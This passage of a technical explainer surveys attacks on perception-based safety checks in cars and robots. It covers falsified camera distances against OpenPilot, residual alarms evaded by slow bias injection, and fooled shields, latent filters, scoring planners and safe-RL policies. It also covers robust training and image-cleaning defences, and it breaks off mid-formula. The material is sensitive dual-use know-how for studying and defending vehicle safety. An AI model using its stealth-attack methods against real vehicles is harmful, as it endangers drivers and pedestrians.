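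Zhou and colleagues measured errors much larger than the 5-metre error. They ran OpenPilot on a Lexus NX and altered the camera frames in software before the frames reached the network. OpenPilot overestimated the distance to the car ahead by an average of 16.2 metres when the Lexus was parked 10 to 50 metres behind it, and by 15.3 metres on the road. With a constant 15-metre error, the filter in the braking example would even permit slight acceleration at 22 metres, and a car under a constant-speed command would hit the obstacle at about 10.8 m/s (39 km/h).

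OpenPilot does not use this barrier function, but Zhou and colleagues' results show that a safety check can protect much less when it shares the corrupted image. They took 1,000 simulated runs that all ended in a collision without safety features, and added emergency braking, a simulated driver and limits on commands. The attack still succeeded in 82.6% of runs when emergency braking used the same altered images, the same rate as with emergency braking switched off. When emergency braking used a separate, uncorrupted camera, the attack succeeded in 48.7% of runs, because braking activated in every run but often too late.

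They also tested a real Lexus in closed loop, using a mock lead car made of plastic pipe with a picture of a car's rear on it. Without the attack, the Lexus followed the mock car at about 5 mph. When the attack altered the images, the Lexus drove into it 1.5 to 2.2 seconds after the warning. The collision is good evidence that a false distance can defeat the whole braking system. It is weaker evidence about what printed patches can do, because the attack ran inside the car's software and recalculated the changes to the image during the drive.

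### What an observer does with a false measurement

So far the filter has received each distance directly from the network. Most control systems instead use an observer, which predicts the next state from the vehicle's physics and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. For the distance to a stationary obstacle, a simple observer is

dd̂/dt = −v + K(y − d̂)

where y is the distance measured from the image, d̂ is the estimate and K is the observer gain. The difference y − d̂ is the residual. A high gain makes the estimate follow the camera closely, while a low gain gives more weight to the prediction.

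Suppose the estimate starts out correct, the gain K is 2 per second, and the measurement suddenly becomes 5 metres too long. The estimate is wrong by 0.5 metres after one frame and by 4.3 metres after a second. A brief error therefore does little harm, but a persistent one enters the estimate almost in full. The observer also delays recovery, since half of the estimate's error remains 0.35 seconds after correct measurements return. Lowering the gain slows the attack, but it equally slows the car's response to a real obstacle.

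Many systems also raise an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold δ. With a threshold of half a metre, the sudden 5-metre jump would trigger it at once. But an alarm on each residual does not limit the total error. If every residual is half a metre in the same direction, the alarm stays silent and the estimate drifts at

Kδ = 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre per second

A 5-metre error then takes five seconds to build up. At 15 m/s the car covers 75 metres in that time, so the attack would have to begin when the obstacle was nearly 100 metres away. This gives some protection to a car approaching a fixed obstacle, but less to a car following another vehicle, because the drift can continue for minutes. The threshold in this example is also strict for a camera. With a 2-metre threshold, the same error would take only 1.25 seconds to build up.

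The idea of hiding a false offset by introducing it slowly is older than adversarial patches. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) calls it a bias injection attack and calculates the largest steady offset that a detector would miss.

A patch might avoid the alarm more simply if it is already there when the car first detects the obstacle. The observer then starts from the false distance and has no earlier, correct value to compare it with. A constant 5-metre offset produces no residual, because the measured distance shrinks at the rate the car's speed predicts. A 23% error is easier to catch, since it makes a stationary obstacle appear to approach at 18.4 m/s when the speedometer shows 15 m/s.

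### How much error can stay below the alarm?

Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculate the worst-case estimation error for linear systems when the attacker controls every measurement and keeps each residual below the threshold. They find the error can grow without limit unless the system is stable by itself, meaning it returns to rest without control. A car's position is not stable in this sense, because the car returns to the lane centre only if it is steered there.

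Even a stable system can have a large error. In the worked example, the error never exceeds 1.22 in normal operation, but the bound rises to 19.37 under attack. About 14.4 of this comes from the false residuals. The other 5.0 comes from ordinary disturbances, which the observer can no longer correct because it has lost its real measurements. The safety filter in the simulation allowed for an error of 1.22, but the attack still drove the system out of the safe set.

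A lower threshold reduces the damage but causes more false alarms. Stafström and colleagues simulated 1,000 random systems and found that many could lower the threshold to three-quarters of the smallest value that rules out false alarms and still have few of them. If that also held for the worked example, the bound under attack would fall from 19.4 to about 15.8, but no threshold could bring it down to 1.22. Stafström and colleagues also designed an observer that narrows the gap but has a somewhat larger error in normal driving.

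In Arnström and Teixeira's analysis, residuals below the alarm threshold can raise the rate at which the apparent safety margin changes by as much as δ‖Kᵀ∇h‖, where δ is the threshold, K is the observer gain and ∇h is the sensitivity of the margin to each part of the state. In the braking example, this is the same 1 metre per second.

In one simulation, the controller constantly pushes an object towards a boundary, where the filter would stop it if there were no attack. Although the alarm threshold was only 0.001, errors chosen by the attacker took the object across the boundary while its estimated position stayed inside. The filter still worked under random errors of the same size. An attack succeeds most easily at the boundary because a filter with no allowance for error lets the estimate come right up to it. Even a small persistent bias then puts the true state on the wrong side.

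The second paper by Arnström and Teixeira suggests that keeping the design secret would not be a strong defence. The simulated attacker did not know the physics, the safe set or the observer gain, but learned enough to attack from 100 seconds of the system's internal signals. The filter was meant to keep an inverted pendulum within 0.25 radians (14 degrees) of vertical and its speed within matching limits. During the attack, the pendulum left the safe set while the estimate remained inside, and the residuals were no larger than measurement noise.

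Both attacks assume that the attacker can change the measurements at will and has information from inside the control system. A printed patch provides neither, and it can't adjust to the current estimate. Sun and colleagues' patch-displaying vehicle comes closer, but it can observe the control system only from outside and has only five patches to choose from. The control-theory results are best read as a worst case for attacks that don't trigger an alarm, and a patch may or may not come close to it.

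### Checking the direction of the residuals

Honest measurement errors should push the estimate sometimes towards danger and sometimes away from it. Arnström and Teixeira use this to detect the attack. Their detector calculates

ρ = ∇h(x̂)ᵀK(y − ŷ) / (δ‖Kᵀ∇h(x̂)‖)

where ŷ is the measurement that the observer predicted. The numerator is the amount by which the latest correction increases the apparent safety margin, and the denominator scales it. With the usual Euclidean norm, ρ lies between −1 and 1 for any residual below the alarm threshold. In the braking example ρ is simply the residual divided by δ, positive when the obstacle looks further away than predicted.

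The detector averages ρ over a quarter of a second and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.9. In the simulation it detected the attack after about 0.2 seconds and raised no alarm for random errors of the same size. It needs almost no extra computation, since the filter and observer already calculate most of the terms.

However, the simulated attacker did not know about this detector. An attacker who did could keep the average just below 0.9 and still get nearly 90% of the original drift. A threshold of 0.3 would cut the drift much further, but ordinary modelling errors might then set off the alarm. For example, if the observer assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, every residual will be positive while that car accelerates. The detector would also miss a patch that caused a constant offset from the start, because the residual would be zero.

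### Attacks that no detector can find

A better detector might combine all the measurements over a longer time. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, ask when even the best possible detector would fail. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's chance of raising an alarm under attack exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε. If ε is 0.01, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm during such an attack at most 6% of the time.

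They prove that such attacks exist if two main conditions hold, along with technical limits on how sharply the physics and the controller can vary. The first is that the vehicle is unstable without control, so deviations from its course grow unless corrected. The second is that the controller normally brings the vehicle back quickly, which means that good control can make an attack harder to detect. If the attacker makes all the sensors report a vehicle close to its proper course, a good controller soon makes the reported motion look like normal driving, while the real vehicle moves further and further off course.

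Khazraei and colleagues simulated lane keeping at 25 m/s (90 km/h), where a camera measured the car's position in the lane and a separate sensor measured its heading. They ran the attack 1,000 times against two standard detectors, both set to a 5% false-alarm rate. The car moved away from the lane centre, and the average number of alarms did not change.

The attack can be very slow, though. A hidden initial heading error of 0.001 radians moves a car travelling at 25 m/s sideways by 2.5 centimetres per second. The car needs 36 seconds to drift the 0.9 metres to the edge of its lane, which gives an attentive driver plenty of time to notice. A larger initial error would make the car drift faster but would be easier to detect.

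The attack also requires far more than a patch. The attacker must know the vehicle's dynamics, falsify the heading sensor to match the camera, and supply a consistent image at every moment, which Khazraei and colleagues expect would mean altering the images electronically. A patch alone doesn't falsify the other sensors' readings, so a detector can compare them with the camera, but the comparison may still be ambiguous. If a patch makes the lane appear to bend left and the car follows it, the gyroscope measures a left turn, just as it would on a real bend.

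The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be insecure. Khazraei and colleagues say that stability without control could provide security, but they leave the formal analysis for later work.

### When the obstacle looks too close

An attacker can also make the scene look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the car is still travelling at 15 m/s but the obstacle is 60 metres away, so no braking is necessary. If the image makes the obstacle look 30 metres away, the filter requires braking of 2.3 m/s². If the obstacle does not exist, the car brakes on an open road, and a vehicle close behind may run into it.

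At short range, underestimating the distance can leave the filter with no permitted action. When the obstacle 22 metres away looks only 17 metres away, h appears to be −3.75 and the filter requires braking at 7.5 m/s², more than the brakes can supply. Any underestimate of more than 1.25 metres has this effect. The obvious fallback here is full braking, which is only 0.5 m/s² harder than the car needs. The right fallback is much less obvious for a car that also has to steer, or for a robot that might fall over if it stopped.

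Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, call this infeasibility a well-known limitation of optimisation-based safety filters. They add that a filter which considers only the current step can resolve one violation while moving the robot into a position with no safe action. Without falsifying any sensor, they caused collisions on a real humanoid robot by inserting ordinary-looking tasks that led it into such positions.

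A common remedy is a slack variable, s, which lets the filter break the barrier condition at a price:

minimise (b − b_proposed)² + w·s² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − s and s ≥ 0

A solution now always exists, but the weight w determines how much safety the filter gives up to stay close to the proposed action. If the controller proposes no braking and the obstacle appears to be 17 metres away, a weight of 10 produces full braking, while a weight of 0.1 produces only 2.9 m/s². The low weight is dangerous even with the correct distance of 22 metres, because the filter brakes at 2.1 m/s² when 5.5 m/s² is necessary and available. Dean and colleagues therefore recommend a large penalty. One of the filters that Bao and colleagues tested avoids the trade-off by first finding the smallest possible slack and then choosing the action closest to the proposal. This method would brake at 5.5 m/s² for the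 correct distance and fully for the false one.

In lane keeping, a single position error can make one edge look safer than it is and the other more dangerous. Suppose a car is half a metre right of centre in the 12-foot lane, but the camera system places it half a metre left. The right edge is 0.4 metres away but appears to be 1.4 metres away, so the filter permits further drift to the right. If the controller had better position data and steered back to the left at 1.5 m/s, the filter would calculate a margin of −0.16 metres at the left edge and oppose the correction.

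## What changes when the safety check is a shield or a neural network?

A barrier-function filter turns a small error in distance into a small error in the required braking. A shield instead looks up a list of permitted actions for the state that the perception system outputs, so one wrong label can replace the whole list. Many learned safety checks take the camera image directly as input, so an attacker may be able to change their output without first creating a false distance or position.

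### One wrong label

A shield for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing might distinguish only two states. The car may continue, slow down or stop if the crossing is "clear", but may only stop if it is "blocked". When the network labels a blocked crossing as clear, the shield permits all three actions, including the one that causes a collision, so the error removes all of the shield's protection.

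How easily an attacker can change the label depends on the network's confidence. If the network gives "blocked" a probability of 0.52 and "clear" 0.48, shifting 0.03 from "blocked" to "clear" changes the label. At 0.95 and 0.05, the shift has to exceed 0.45.

Coarse states also make a shield less sensitive to some errors. If a shield divides a taxiway into strips 2 metres wide, an attack that shifts an aircraft's estimated position by half a metre has no effect when the aircraft is in the middle of a strip, but near the edge, a few centimetres are enough to put the estimate in the wrong strip.

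### Keeping several possible states

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, proposed a shield that does not rely on a single label. Their perception network outputs a set C of plausible states, and the shield permits only the actions that are safe in all of them:

permitted(C) = actions in permitted(s) for every state s in C

If the set is {clear, blocked}, the car may only stop.

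Conformal prediction is a method for choosing which states belong in the set. In the simplest version, an engineer runs the network on calibration images whose true states are known and records the probability it gives to each true state. If that probability is at least 0.08 for 95% of the images, the set for a new image includes every state to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.08. Apart from a small correction for the number of calibration images, this set contains the true state 95% of the time, provided that the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the sets will be larger.

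Suppose the network assigns an ordinary image of a blocked crossing a probability of 0.85 for "clear" and 0.15 for "blocked". The most likely label is wrong, but the conformal prediction set includes both states, so the car stops. A patch optimised to raise the probability of "clear" might change these to 0.99 and 0.01. The set would then contain only "clear", and the shield would let the car continue. Conformal prediction helps when the network is unsure, but attacks can make a network confidently wrong, as the toaster patch did.

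The 95% guarantee does not cover the patched image. It requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to occur in any order. An attacker who searches for an image on which the method fails breaks this condition. Adding patched images to the calibration data would restore exchangeability only if future attacks were like the ones in the data. The 95% is also an average over all images, so even without an attacker, the failures could all occur at one kind of crossing.

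The condition can also fail in ordinary operation. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated their network on simulated images of a small robot placed at random on a taxiway, but a robot steering under a shield visits some positions much more often than others. They left a safety guarantee for this case to future work and did not test image attacks.

Sometimes the plausible states have no permitted action in common. If an aircraft might be at either edge of the taxiway, turning left could be unsafe in one case and turning right in the other. Going straight might be unsafe in both if the aircraft is also angled outwards. The shield then permits no action, and the aircraft is "stuck". In the simulations, a higher confidence level made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck. An aircraft on a taxiway can probably stop, but a car in fast traffic may have no equally safe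 fallback. An attacker could also cause this deliberately with an image that makes the network unsure.

### Evidence that builds up over time

The shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses earlier observations as well as the current one. It keeps a range of probabilities for each state and updates that range after every output from the network, using the network's error rates. Engineers can only estimate those rates from limited data, so each is an interval instead of a single number. The shield permits an action if the probability that the action is safe is at least β throughout the range.

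Their worked example has two states, which could be the two states of the crossing. The probability that it is clear starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The network reports "clear" 70% to 90% of the time when the crossing is clear and 20% to 40% of the time when it is blocked. After one report of "clear", the lowest probability consistent with these intervals is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

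and the highest is 0.87. If β is 0.6, the car may not continue yet.

A second report of "clear" raises the lower limit to 0.67, and a fifth raises it to 0.92. This is reasonable if errors are independent, but a patch can cause a false report in every frame, and each one raises the limit further. The safety guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals, and the patch has raised one of those rates from at most 40% to nearly 100%.

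Scarbro and Mangal compared their interval shield with the conformal one in a simulated taxiing task of 20 steps. At the setting with the fewest failures, the conformal shield let the aircraft exceed its position or heading limits in 12.5% of runs and left it stuck in 85.5%, so 2% of runs finished safely. The interval shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%, so 22% finished. When the researchers searched the intervals for the most harmful error rates, failures rose to 15.5% for the conformal shield and 39% for the interval shield. They call this condition adversarial, but it is much milder than an image attack, which can push the error rates outside the intervals.

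The formal guarantee also weakens with every step. Even with β at 0.95 and no other source of risk, the guaranteed probability of 20 safe steps is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

### Safety checks that use the image directly

Some dangers are hard to express as distances and speeds, such as a robot spilling a drink or knocking over a stack of blocks. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that learns to recognise them from camera images. An encoder E compresses the image o into a list of numbers z, the latent state. A world model f predicts how z will change if the robot takes action a, and a classifier ℓ identifies failures:

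z = E(o)  z′ = f(z, a)  failure if ℓ(z) < 0

A reachability calculation over the world model's predicted futures then gives each latent state z a safety value V(z), which the filter uses the way an ordinary reachability filter uses V(x). A neural barrier function similarly replaces the formula for h with a trained network.

For small changes to the image, an attacker with a perturbation bound ε can raise the learned safety value by up to about

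ε × Σ over pixels i of |∂V/∂oᵢ|

This is the same arithmetic as in the earlier linear lane model, applied to the safety verdict instead of the lane offset. Latent states also have no units, so an engineer can't check them against a speedometer the way they can check distances.

The system is most vulnerable when the planner and the filter use the same latent state, z. If a perturbation moves z from a value typical of a blocked road to one typical of a clear road, the planner proposes to accelerate and the filter approves. Each responds correctly to the z it receives, so a single false z is enough to affect both. OpenPilot's lane departure warning failed in a similar way because it shared a lane detector with the steering. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) describes world models as a central point of failure because a compromised model can affect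 planning, evaluation and training at once. It identifies the encoder as the component whose robustness matters most.

Giving the filter its own encoder makes the attacker's task harder, because one image must mislead two networks in compatible ways. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three designs, and the filter with a separate safety encoder blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. The comparison tested ordinary operation, not attacks. Even in ordinary operation, a safe state and an unsafe one can be encoded as the same latent state, so the filter treats them the same way. Under attack, both encoders would still receive the same pixels, and Zhu and colleagues' AdvAD has shown that one patch can work against two different detectors.

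Latent filters can also fail without an attacker. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that these filters can produce unsafe behaviour when the latent state lacks the information that determines safety. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that the filters' training and decisions both depend on imagined futures.

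*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious when the world model predicts badly. It compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the current image, uses recent differences between them to build a range of plausible states, and acts on the lowest safety value in that range. This should help against a perturbation that appears suddenly. But both states depend on the camera, so the filter might miss a steady error present from the start, as might the alarms on distance measurements.

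### Planners that score their own plans

Some recent driving planners combine the proposal and the check in one network. They convert the camera images into a map of features seen from above, use it to score each path in a fixed set, and choose the path with the highest score. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents DERAIL, an attack on this design. If a safe path scores 2.1 and an unsafe one 2.0, the attacker has to change the difference by only slightly more than 0.1 to make the planner choose the unsafe one. The four planners attacked in the paper had no further safety check after the scoring.

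A general attack on a planner's features may not be enough to cause collisions. When Bouzidi and colleagues tried to make the features of DiffusionDrive, one of the planners, as different as possible from normal, its collision rate stayed at about 1%. DERAIL instead optimises the perturbation for dangerous motion, such as driving forward regardless of traffic, drifting sideways or braking abruptly.

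They tested the attack on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The digital version changed the front camera's pixels by at most 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.0% to 38.4%. It also raised the rates of three versions of another planner, GTRS, two of which have separate learned scores for dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. The version without those scores went from 11.3% to 50.7%. GTRS-Aug, which has them, did little better, going from 9.5% to 45.0%. GTRS-Dense, which also has them, went from 7.9% to 25.8%, the lowest rate of the four under attack. Learned safety scores are not an independent check if they use the same corrupted features.

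Bouzidi and colleagues digitally inserted a patch on the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres ahead, and reported 100% success against all four planners on one driving log, but they counted any fall in the overall driving score as a success. A patch with a random texture also achieved 100% success against two of the planners, although it lowered the score of one, GTRS-Aug, by just 0.01%. Judging by the percentages, the researchers seem to have counted success once per log, in which case a single log could produce only 0% or 100%.

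Collision rates are more informative, but the log was small. Every rate is a multiple of one-twelfth, which is consistent with 12 scenes. If so, the DERAIL patch caused between one and three extra collisions per planner. The random-texture control raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 16.7% to 25%, although the paper's text describes collision rates under that control as unchanged.

The results averaged over all the logs are a better guide:

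| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random texture | Collisions, DERAIL patch | "Success", random texture | "Success", DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 44.8% | 68.7% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 55.2% | 61.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 47.8% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 41.8% | 52.2% |

The patch clearly endangers DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug, but it adds only 1.4 percentage points to the collision rate of GTRS-DP, the planner most vulnerable to the digital attack. The "success" rate is a poor measure of danger, because on GTRS-Aug it hardly differs from the random texture's even though collisions more than tripled.

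These experiments also favoured the attacker, who had white-box access and optimised each patch on the same scenes used to test it. Digital perturbations made for one family of planners had almost no effect on the other. NAVSIM simulates a car following a single planned path and does not supply new camera images as the car moves, so the experiments couldn't test whether the planner would have corrected itself a moment later.

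Smoothing the images reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate under digital attack from 44% to 27% on a smaller set of logs, but barely helped the GTRS planners. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding a geometric safety check that does not rely on learning. The check would work best if it got obstacle positions from a sensor other than the camera.

### Policies trained to be safe

In safe reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost of safety violations below a limit κ. During training, a network called a cost critic estimates the future cost of each action. Often no separate check remains after training, so the vehicle's safety depends on the policy receiving accurate observations.

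Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) explained in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* why such policies are fragile. If breaking a rule would earn more reward, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit, κ. Similarly, a delivery driver paid by the trip has an incentive to drive at exactly the speed limit, so a speedometer that reads slightly low is enough to cause speeding.

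Their first attack uses the cost critic, Q_c, as a guide:

maximise Q_c(s, π(s̃)) subject to ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε

Here s is the true state, s̃ is the false observation and π is the policy. The attacker looks for the observation that makes the policy choose the action with the highest predicted cost. The attacker can therefore use a network trained to recognise danger to find dangerous actions. The second attack maximises reward instead, which also leads to violations when unsafe behaviour earns more reward.

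In one task, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. Under either attack, its average safety cost rose from 0.16 to 184, while its reward rose from 561 to 625. Anyone monitoring only the reward would have seen an improvement. The policies received numerical observations, not camera images, so the experiment concerns what happens after perception has gone wrong.

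Liu and colleagues then used adversarial training, which exposed the policies to these attacks as they learned. On the same task, the cost under attack fell to almost zero, but the reward without an attack was 10% lower. In a second task, where the car drove in a circle, the cost fell from 39 to 1.4 under one attack and from 89 to 9.0 under the other, but the reward without an attack fell by 40%.

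Later results are less encouraging. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked policies without access to their parameters or critics. They trained substitute models on 20 recordings of safe behaviour and on practice in a similar environment. On the circle task, the attack raised the cost of an ordinary policy to 97. The policies that Liu and colleagues had adversarially trained still reached 65 and 67. One version of another defence, which penalises a policy for changing its actions when the observation changes slightly, kept the cost to 0.8.

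Liu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. The size of the perturbation may explain part of the difference, since they trained and tested on the circle task with a bound of 0.05, while Fan and colleagues used 0.10 in their comparison. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained policy for each defence and task.

More cautious policies withstood attacks better. On the speed task, some policies drove more slowly and had no cost under attack at bounds up to 0.10. At a bound of 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy. This supports the explanation that policies are fragile because they operate right at the safety limit.

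In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate the worst future cost when the attacker's perturbations are linked over time and can grow stronger. Across four tasks, they report costs under attack up to 191 times lower than with existing methods, though a ratio like this can become very large simply because the remaining cost is close to zero.

Fan and colleagues also tested their attack on a small camera-driven robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of 20 runs without an attack and none of five with random perturbations of the same maximum size. An encoder reduced each camera image to 128 numbers, and the attack altered those numbers inside the software, along with the measured speed and turning rate. The test did not show whether a patch in front of the camera could cause the same changes, because a trackside attacker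 is limited to combinations of numbers that some real image would produce.

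## How much does robust training of the perception network help?

If one false estimate can defeat a filter, a shield and a planner, an obvious remedy is to make the perception network harder to fool. Adversarial training tries to do this by training the network on inputs perturbed to maximise its error. It can greatly reduce the error from attacks that resemble those used in training. Results against other attacks are mixed, and most measure the network's output rather than the vehicle's behaviour.

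### Training against an attacker

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote the attacker into the training objective:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training images. The inner maximization is the white-box attacker's problem from before. The outer minimization adjusts the network's parameters θ as in ordinary training, but on the perturbed images. The answer y stays the same because a stop sign with slightly altered pixels is still a stop sign.

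In practice, adversarial training takes a batch of images, runs several steps of projected gradient descent on each to raise the loss, and then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. It has to repeat the attack for every batch because each adjustment changes which perturbations work best. The attack can miss the worst perturbation, so adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust.

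For the linear lane model, with the absolute error as the loss, the inner maximum has an exact formula:

|w·x − y| + ε Σ|wᵢ|

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second is the most an attacker can add. With 10,000 weights of size 0.002 and ε = 0.02, the second term is 0.4 metres. Training can reduce the second term by making the model rely on fewer pixels. If the model used only 1,000 pixels, with weights of size 0.01, the attacker could add only 0.2 metres.

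But if a patch covers 400 of those pixels that lie close together and changes each by 0.5, it moves the estimate by 400 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2 metres, compared with 0.4 metres before training. Training would have halved the damage from small pixel changes but made the damage from a patch five times worse. A real network need not behave this way, but nothing in the training objective prevents it.

Adversarial training also takes longer than ordinary training. Each attack step requires about as much computation as an ordinary update, so training with a ten-step attack requires roughly eleven times as much computation. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a depth network from scratch took around 70 hours on one graphics processor, while adapting an existing one took 10 hours.

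Robust training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, because the weights that work best on those images may be ones an attacker can exploit. A common compromise is to mix unaltered images into the training data. *IPG* (2025), which trains object detectors on patches, uses equal numbers of patched and unaltered images.

### Detectors and unfamiliar attacks

Robustly trained object detectors still do much worse under attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares three published robust training methods. RobustDet, which adjusts the network's weights depending on whether an image looks adversarial, scored higher than the other two, more conventional forms of adversarial training, on both clean and attacked images. Even so, its mean average precision was at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

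A detector may also be robust only to attacks like those used in its training. *LipSSD* (2026) points out that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack objective, perturbation bound and loss, which may limit how well it works against other attacks. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They retrained three defences on a large collection of patches, then tried them on two kinds they had left out, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. The table gives the average precision for detecting people.

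| Defence after retraining | Five kinds of patch used in training | AdvCloak | AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-YOLO | 71–79 | 22 | 38 |
| SAC | 71–77 | 71 | 64 |
| NAPGuard | 85–86 | 73 | 71 |

Of the three defences, Ad-YOLO is the closest to adversarial training, because its designers alternated between optimising the patch and the detector. It handled familiar patches well but failed on most unfamiliar ones. SAC and NAPGuard, which use a separate network to locate the patch, generalised much better. Training on varied patches particularly helped SAC, which had scored only 4 on AdvCloak before retraining.

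*ARMOR* (2026), which trains detectors to find cars in aerial images despite patches, mainly measures the detector's confidence in the real cars. A detector could score well by reporting cars everywhere, so the paper also uses average precision, which penalises false alarms.

### Does training on pixel changes stop a patch?

Robust training can help, but the evidence for detectors is limited. *UV-Attack* (2025) tested a version of RobustDet trained on two kinds of digital perturbation. A patch reduced its mean average precision from 1.0 to 0.85. The drop is fairly small, but the attackers had optimised the patch on a different detector, so a patch optimised on RobustDet itself could reduce precision further.

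*SABER* (2025) tested adversarial training on BEVDet, a network that locates objects in three dimensions from camera images. The researchers replaced 10% of its training data with images perturbed by projected gradient descent and trained it for two more epochs, or passes through the data. An adversarial object made for the original network still reduced accuracy substantially. The training was light, and a longer course might have worked better.

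Cheng and colleagues made a more careful comparison for depth networks. Their networks learn from video without true distances as labels, so the researchers could not use the usual loss. They pasted a picture of a car into two neighbouring frames, as if it were on a board 5 to 10 metres away. The attack step altered the picture to make the car look more distant. The training step then used the estimated depths to reconstruct one frame from the other. A wrong depth puts pixels in the wrong place, so training the network to reconstruct the frame accurately also corrects its depth estimates.

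They trained one version against small changes to every pixel of the object (ε = 0.1), and another against changes of any size to at most a tenth of the object's pixels. The second attack is closer to a patch, although the altered pixels need not be next to each other. The table shows the results in metres for a network called Monodepth2. The first row is the average error on ordinary street scenes, and the other rows show how far each attack moved the estimate.

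| Test | Original network | Trained on small pixel changes | Trained on patch-like changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.13 | 2.17 | 2.16 |
| Every pixel, ε = 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Every pixel, ε = 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.81 | 3.46 |
| A tenth of the pixels | 6.08 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| A third of the pixels | 9.99 | 4.32 | 0.52 |
| Patch over a tenth of the object | 2.71 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Both kinds of training barely reduced ordinary accuracy, and training on small pixel changes protected against the patch as well as the patch-like training did. However, the patch was the weakest attack in the table. When the attacker could choose a third of the pixels and change them freely, the network trained on small changes was wrong by 4.32 metres, eight times the error of the network given patch-like training. On a second network, DepthHints, the patch moved the original estimate by only 0.70 metres,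 which left little for training to improve.

These are large gains. In the earlier braking example, a lasting overestimate of 5 metres caused a crash, while one of 0.4 metres would use up only part of the 2-metre buffer. But the table averages errors over objects 5 to 30 metres away, which could hide larger errors at the distances where the car has to brake.

Stronger attacks than those tested may exist. Perturbations made on other networks moved the patch-trained network's estimate by 0.22 to 0.29 metres, about the same as the 0.25 metres from the white-box attack on a tenth of the pixels. If both tests had the same limit on altered pixels, the white-box attack should have done clearly better, because it uses the network's parameters. Its search may have got stuck before it found the worst perturbation.

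### Cleaning the image instead

A car maker could avoid retraining if software removed the perturbation before the image reached the network. Sato and colleagues tried five such methods against the Dirty Road Patch:

- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail
- bit-depth reduction, which rounds brightness to fewer levels
- random noise, added to drown out the pattern
- median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood
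- an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image and reconstructs it

The patch succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios at settings that still let the car drive normally in every scenario when there was no attack. Stronger settings stopped more attacks but also made the car leave its lane when there was no patch.

Sato and colleagues suggest that these methods suit perturbations too faint to see. Bit-depth reduction, for example, rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. With eight levels on a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 0.14 apart, so rounding usually erases a change of 0.02 but not one of 0.5. A dirty road patch consists of visible blotches, and a blur strong enough to erase them is likely to damage the lane markings too.

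Newer defences try to find the patch and remove only that part of the image. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, patches meant to hide people reduced average precision to 30.7 across 11 detectors. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5. NutNet took about 71 milliseconds per image, while a camera that records 20 frames a second allows only 50 milliseconds. Another defence, PAD, scored almost as well but needed around 30 seconds per image.

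A defence that removes suspected patches from an image can also erase a pedestrian, hiding them from the detector just as an attack would. When Zheng and colleagues tested PAD on photographs of printed patches, it found and removed the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches.

### Attackers who know the defence

Those scores came from patches made to fool the detector alone. An attacker who can buy the same car can also study its defence and include it in the optimisation. If the defence applies a cleaning operation T to each image, the attacker's problem becomes

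maximise L(θ, T(x + δ), y)

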